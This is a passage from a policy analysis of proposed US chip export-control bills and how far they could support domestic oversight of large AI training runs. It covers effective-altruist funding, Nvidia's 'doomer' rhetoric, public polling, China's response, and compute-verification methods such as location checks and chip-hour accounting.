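They may sincerely regard chip controls as a safety measure. According to the Washington Examiner, many supporters of effective altruism favor the controls because China is interested in military AI and lacks guardrails on research. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and many worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. Dario Amodei asked for both supply chain control and mandatory safety tests at the 2023 Senate hearing.

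Some groups also wanted chip controls before they could have known that the domestic bills would stall. In October 2023, Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* described several new organizations, some of them pushing for limits on advanced AI models or tighter controls on chip exports. ARI, one of the new organizations, was co-founded by the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend, who said he was paying for it himself.

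Supporters sometimes give different reasons to other audiences. On LessWrong, a forum where many readers worry about AI catastrophe, Rehman complained that some of the Chip Security Act's deadlines were longer than "my AI timelines", meaning Rehman's estimate of the time left before AI becomes extremely powerful. Rehman also compared chip audits with nuclear inspections. These arguments are much closer to Shavit's than to the Action Fund's.

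Critics have also raised concerns about staff. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays for technology specialists to work in government, started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds many effective altruist groups. Banks's office had a Horizon fellow before he introduced the GAIN AI Act, the Washington Examiner reported, and another fellow worked on export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called such placements a conflict of interest.

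Banks's office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether the office's fellow had helped shape the bill. Horizon said that it takes no policy positions and that the offices direct the fellows' work. A person close to the institute said that some fellows are skeptical of both effective altruism and export controls. The funding and placements are on record, but there is no public evidence that a fellow wrote the bill.

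The placement of Horizon fellows can't explain much of the difference in outcome between the export-control and domestic bills. By 2023, fellows were also working for the Senate Commerce Committee, where the Romney and Hawley–Blumenthal bills later stalled.

### The "doomer" charge

Nvidia used the safety groups' concerns against the chip bills. In September 2025, as Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, the company said that Biden's AI Diffusion Rule had been "based on doomer science fiction" and that nobody should revive it. A "doomer" is someone who thinks AI could destroy humanity. In the same statement, published in Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025), Nvidia accused "pundits" of feeding Congress fake news about chip supply.

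The New York Times reported that Nvidia later portrayed the Republican proposals as left-wing paranoia, which shocked the Republicans who supported them. Banks replied that nothing was more "America First" than keeping American chips from the country's enemies. Nvidia could have made as much as $50 billion from AI chip sales to China over the following year.

Others have used the word against domestic rules. A Wall Street Journal report quoted in Pixel Envy says "pro-AI forces" apply it to groups linked to effective altruism that support state-level AI safeguards. James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, a conservative advocacy group, wrote that effective altruists were promoting "far-fetched science fiction scenarios" and that their approach would leave America weaker and China stronger. Opponents of AI safety groups can also use the China argument, so it is less clear that safety groups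 could win simply by adopting it.

In July 2026 Huang again told Washington not to believe "science fiction" about AI. He added that some companies hoped for regulations that would give them an advantage. Axios noted that he didn't name the companies, and that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had been warning about AI risks, are major partners of Nvidia.

The charge is partly true. Some of the organizations behind the chip bills do worry that AI could cause a catastrophe, and donors who share that worry pay for some of the research. But the bills' main sponsors, including Banks, Mast and Tom Cotton, are conservative Republicans who talk about the Chinese military, not about AI destroying humanity. Huang has also acknowledged that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, which is a problem whether or not the people complaining about it fear an AI catastrophe.

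### What the public thinks

In a national defense survey that the Ronald Reagan Institute published on December 3, 64% of respondents chose preventing China from gaining a military advantage in advanced AI as the top priority for semiconductor trade policy, and 24% chose letting American companies sell their technology abroad. A smaller majority, 57% to 36%, supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China.

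Banks told a defense conference that more than 60% of Americans don't want to send China the best chips. He seems to have taken the number from the question about priorities, since the question about actual limits got 57%. The wording of the priorities question may have helped his side, because it set a Chinese military advantage against corporate sales.

Neither question was about duties on American AI developers, so the survey can't show whether those would be less popular. Other evidence suggests that voters don't object to AI rules in general. Both Republican-led and Democratic-led states have passed or considered them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, though the House had passed the bill with the moratorium in it. Trump then issued an order against those laws. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going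 to Emerge* described the order as a challenge to the will of voters in both Republican and Democratic states.

Some senators may have rejected the moratorium only to protect their states' powers, not because they supported a federal testing law. Still, it is hard to argue from this evidence that the public wanted chip controls but opposed domestic rules.

### Did anything actually shift?

The rival account is that supporters of AI oversight never turned from domestic rules to export controls, because both efforts existed from the beginning and export controls got further. The dates support this account. BIS issued its first broad chip controls in October 2022, nine months before the Senate hearing with Bengio, Russell and Amodei. In their September 2023 framework, Blumenthal and Hawley called for export controls and developer licenses on the same page.

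Some organizations worked on both export controls and domestic oversight. The Washington Examiner reported that in October 2023 Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a large research organization, told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a major White House action expected the next week. He almost certainly meant the executive order Biden signed that month, which required reports on large training runs.

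Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) argues that CSET, the Georgetown center that Matheny founded, effectively directed the 2022 chip controls. CSET received money from Open Philanthropy, and several of its current and former members held senior White House positions and had written in favor of such controls. People connected to CSET were therefore in a position to influence the decision, but this doesn't show how much they did. If the article is right, people close to the AI safety movement were promoting chip controls well before any domestic bill failed.

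Individual members of Congress also did not give up on domestic oversight when they backed export controls. Hawley cosponsored the Chip Security Act and was still demanding a vote on his testing bill a year later. Representative Ted Lieu cosponsored the House version and also asked Democratic leaders for a select committee on AI.

The rival account fits the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act best. Both extend the controls that BIS began in 2022, and Congress could easily have written them even if nobody had proposed inspecting training runs.

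This explanation fits the Chip Security Act less well. Researchers at CNAS and IAPS had proposed security features and location checks in 2024, partly out of concern about what advanced AI could do. Cotton's May 2025 bill required location checks and ordered a study of workload verification, an idea much like Shavit's. The resemblance is unlikely to be a coincidence, but no public record shows where the bill's drafters got either provision. A later version kept the location checks but dropped workload verification from the required study. That change is the clearest evidence in the text of a bill of a turn from overseeing AI to controlling exports, if there was one.

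## What chip export bills do for AI safety inside the United States

Apart from the study of workload verification, the export bills cover where chips are and who gets to use them. If they become law, the government could learn a good deal about American chips in Malaysia but nothing about a training run in Texas. Some people who worry about AI catastrophe think the bills would still make later safety rules easier to write and enforce. Others think the bills would make any agreement with China harder to reach.

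### One training run in three places

This example uses the same run of 29,000 H100-class chips for 100 days, which reaches 10^26 FLOP. It assumes that Congress has passed the three chip bills with their remote access provisions and that BIS has written every rule they allow.

If an American developer installs the chips in Texas, neither the developer nor Nvidia has to tell the government anything about the run. The Chip Security Act covers chips that companies export or move around abroad. The amendment that Huizenga offered for the House defense bill in June 2026 states that it does not direct the Commerce Secretary to apply the rules to chips in the United States. The AI OVERWATCH Act might make the run slightly easier, because any chip that Nvidia can't sell to China is available to American buyers.

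One exception is the remote access bill that the House passed in January. It covers any foreigner who uses a chip over a network, so it could apply to an American developer's foreign employee who logs in from Toronto. BIS could require a license if the Secretary found a serious risk to national security. But nobody in Congress's record of the debate suggested using this power against an American developer's staff, and the developer could continue without that employee.

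If the developer built the data center in Malaysia instead, BIS would know more. Under the Chip Security Act, the developer might have to certify periodically that it still had all 29,000 chips. BIS could record their location and user, and demand that information from any company that had sold or guarded them. An official could then work out that the chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 40 days at peak speed. But the official wouldn't know whether the chips were training a model or running a chatbot, and couldn't stop a training run if the model seemed dangerous.

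BIS might not learn about missing chips. Under the committee's March text, which Rehman quotes, the final rule had to require companies to report failed checks. Huizenga's June amendment makes that requirement optional.

In the third case, a Malaysian company owns the data center and rents all the chips to a Chinese-owned AI company. The chips would pass a location check, but BIS could require a license before the Chinese company logged in, and could refuse to grant one. Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, gave nearly the same example in the House debate.

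Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains why BIS generally can't control remote access to chips today. In 2009 the bureau advised that a company supplying computing power doesn't export what its customers make with it, and cloud computing developed under that advice. The Senate's version of the bill, by Dave McCormick and the Oregon Democrat Ron Wyden, specifically mentions training AI models that could help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. It comes closer than any other export bill to regulating what a chip computes, but it applies only to foreigners.

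| | American developer in Texas | American developer in Malaysia | Chinese-owned company renting in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does BIS know where the chips are? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it know who is using them? | No | Yes, if it keeps the optional record | Yes, if it requires a license |
| Does it know about the training run? | No | No | Possibly, from the license application |
| Does it see safety tests of the model? | No | No | No |
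| What could it stop? | Nothing | Later shipments, if the developer breaks the rules | The rental, before training starts |

Washington could therefore know more about a Chinese company's training run in Malaysia than about an American company's run in Texas.

The government can already use export law against an American developer in some cases, as it did when it forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to Mythos. None of the new bills would have given the government information about the model during its training.

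### What a later safety law could build on

Rehman hopes the record of exported chips will help inspectors verify a future AI treaty. It could, because Scher and Thiergart's plan for verifying such a treaty starts with locating chips.

But the record of exported chips would leave out most of the world's AI computing power. According to a 2025 study by the research group Epoch AI, the United States had about 75% of AI supercomputing capacity and China had 15%. The record would miss the American share entirely, and Chinese owners have little reason to cooperate with it. That leaves about 10%, and an inspector trying to verify a treaty would need records of the other 90% far more.

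Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, have written a plan for a worldwide pause. They compare technical limits, tracking and regulation to the legs of a tripod, which is liable to collapse if one is missing. Congress would provide some tracking and some regulation, but no limit on training.

The location checks could also serve as a trial for more ambitious tools. Ansari rates software-based location checks as near-term, meaning engineers can build them without new research, unlike chips that securely count their own operations. Many of these tools depend on a chip keeping a secret key that its owner can't copy. If BIS requires location checks around the world, smugglers will attack those keys, and engineers will learn how secure the keys are.

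The June amendment would help somewhat with this by requiring the Secretary to assess possible improvements within two years and then annually for three more years, each time estimating what it would cost to defeat the checks on a large scale. But it doesn't direct the Secretary to require a location check that needs new hardware, so most companies would probably use the security features their chips already have.

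BIS would also gain some expertise. The Congressional Budget Office expects it to add ten employees under the June amendment. They would have to help produce a report on possible checks within 210 days and draft rules within 270, after consulting experts in hardware security, privacy and AI. BIS ran Biden's survey of large training runs, so a bigger team could help if Congress wanted those reports again. It would help less with the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which assigns model testing to the Energy Department.

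### Would Congress use a longer lead for safety?

Scher and Thiergart suggested that the United States might not need an AI treaty if it kept its lead through strong chip controls and very strong protection of model weights. It could then, at least for a while, regulate its own developers without worrying that someone else would build the same dangerous systems. Amodei had made a similar argument to the Senate in 2023.

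To estimate roughly how much time such a lead might provide, suppose Chinese developers have an eighth as much computing power as American ones, and the amount used to train leading models keeps doubling every six months. The Chinese developers would need three doublings, or 18 months, to match what the Americans can do today. A 90-day review before release, like the one in Romney's bill, would use up a sixth of that lead.

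The real lead could be much shorter, because a Chinese company could steal an American model's weights, or train a small model to imitate it, without buying any chips. Scher and Thiergart's argument depends on preventing theft as well as on chip controls, but the chip bills don't require anyone to protect model weights.

Congress has also shown little sign that it would use the time gained from a longer lead to work on safety. The United States began restricting chip sales to China in October 2022. In the four years since, Congress hasn't passed a law requiring American developers to test or report their largest models. Supporters of the chip bills can fairly answer that some of the same legislators, Hawley above all, want both export controls and domestic safety rules. But so far the United States has gained a longer lead without adopting the stricter domestic rules that were promised in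 exchange.

Concern about China can also reduce support for those rules. A senator who agrees with Mast that the United States is in an AI arms race may be reluctant to slow American developers by even three months, however large their lead.

### China's response

In July 2026 Chow called the plan to put the three measures in the defense bill a new escalation in the technology rivalry between the United States and China. Any worldwide limit on AI training would need China's agreement, and the Chinese government has already denounced the measures.

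The bills might also encourage China to make better chips. Ansari cites a game-theory model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls backfire because the rival country speeds up its own chip development. Very loose controls also fail in the model, because buyers keep getting around them. The model's best results come from targeted enforcement that companies can afford to comply with.

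This matters for safety because almost every plan to oversee AI through chips assumes that only a few companies make the chips. If China builds a large chip industry, American officials can't require location checks or operation counters on its chips. Experts disagree about how soon that could happen. Ansari cites one who thinks China is years, if not decades, from independence, and another who says its newest chips are approaching the performance of recent Western designs.

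The danger is probably smaller for the Chip Security Act than for the AI OVERWATCH Act. A location check doesn't stop legal buyers from getting chips, and it resembles the kind of enforcement that works best in Yoon's model. The ban on Blackwell sales gives Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, but writing it into law for 18 months shouldn't change their plans much, because Trump already refuses to sell them Blackwell chips. The MATCH Act could slow China's chipmakers directly by keeping machines from them, if the allies cooperate.

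Distrust among countries that import chips is harder to fix. Ansari expects them to resist any system that gives the United States power over their data centers. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites with the host government's consent and can't shut down a reactor remotely. Under the Chip Security Act, by contrast, the US Commerce Department could keep the record of chips and decide which checks to accept. Chinese officials who already suspect backdoors in Nvidia's products are unlikely to accept that record as neutral evidence.

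Scher and Thiergart offer two partial replies. Good verification methods have helped countries reach agreements before, and export controls keep advanced chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments would have to sign. Both replies are reasonable, but China would still have to sign. Congress could make the checks somewhat easier to accept by letting an international body see the results, as Shavit wanted for his directory, but none of the bills would do that.

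### From locating chips to overseeing training

Congress would have to extend the location record to chips inside the United States and make it compulsory before location checks could help anyone oversee domestic training. The 2018 law is about exports, so this would probably take a new statute. Developers would also have to declare training runs above a threshold, as they did under Biden's order, so that officials could compare the declarations with the record. An agency would need the power to inspect a site whose chips and declarations didn't match, and to halt a run.

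Foster's planned operating license for advanced chips could supply part of this if he applied it at home.

Much of the early technical work is record-keeping. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which a data center logs what its chips do and inspectors check a sample of the entries. The owner then tries to show that the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

The 29,000 chips in Texas provide about 70 million chip-hours in 100 days. Each chip performs at most 10^15 operations per second, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs at least 28 million chip-hours. To show that nobody completed such a run there, the owner must account for about 42 million chip-hours, or 60% of the total. If the owner proves that the chips spent 50 million hours answering customers' questions, for example, the remaining 20 million are too few for the run.

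Developers could get around this by splitting the run across several sites. If six data centers with 5,000 chips each shared it, each would have too few unexplained chip-hours to look suspicious. Regulators would have to add up the unexplained hours across all the sites, including those with different owners.

Checking the logs is the difficult part. Ansari suggests starting with the operation counters already in H100s, at least for domestic companies that cooperate. Another option is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the chip whose contents even the owner can't read. A developer could use it to prove that a training run stayed below a threshold, or that a model had gone through a certain safety test, without revealing the model. Ansari found that this didn't yet work across many H100s at once, so it couldn't be used to verify a run on 29,000 chips.

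For less cooperative owners, researchers have proposed a separate processor in a tamper-proof case. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could count operations and control which other chips the AI chip connects to. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. In April 2026 Ansari still classified this type of device as being at the research stage. High physical security could take several years, and nobody had published how much the device would slow the chip down.

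Officials could also make a large training run difficult without watching it. Scher and Thiergart describe putting chips in groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. A slow connection can carry a model's text answers, but not the much larger amount of data that chips exchange during ordinary training. The Texas data center would have about 227 such groups.

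This restriction may not last. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers spread over several continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than the leading ones, but better methods could make slow connections less of an obstacle.

### Objections to monitoring American data centers

Some of the sharpest warnings about monitoring come from researchers who support using compute to govern AI. Sastry and colleagues warned that a corrupt or oppressive government could misuse a chip registry. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, in work that Ansari cites, worried that intrusive rules could infringe civil liberties and that central control of computing power could entrench whoever already had it. A president with the power to halt dangerous training runs might also use it against a company that has criticized the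 administration.

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, rejects the approach altogether. He argues that AI compute is just distributed computing, so governing it would require total control of the world's computing networks, which he considers unrealistic at best. Ansari calls this the strongest skeptical position in the literature. The argument is weaker while the largest training runs need tens of thousands of specialized chips, but it would become much stronger if developers learned to train leading models on scattered computers.

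A domestic rule would give chip and cloud companies more to object to. Latham & Watkins expects the remote access bill alone to add substantially to cloud companies' compliance work. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's warning about hackers would also matter more, since the rule would put tracking software in many more American data centers.

Monitoring that only counts chips and hours requires little more than the records cloud companies already keep for billing, and it doesn't reveal customers' code. Checking what the chips compute is far more intrusive. Secure hardware could hide some of the details, but Ansari concludes that no system can offer both perfect privacy and perfect verification.

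Congress could also limit the rules to very large sites. A register that used the cutoff in Biden's order, roughly 100,000 H100s, would exempt universities and small companies, but it would also miss the 29,000 chips in Texas.
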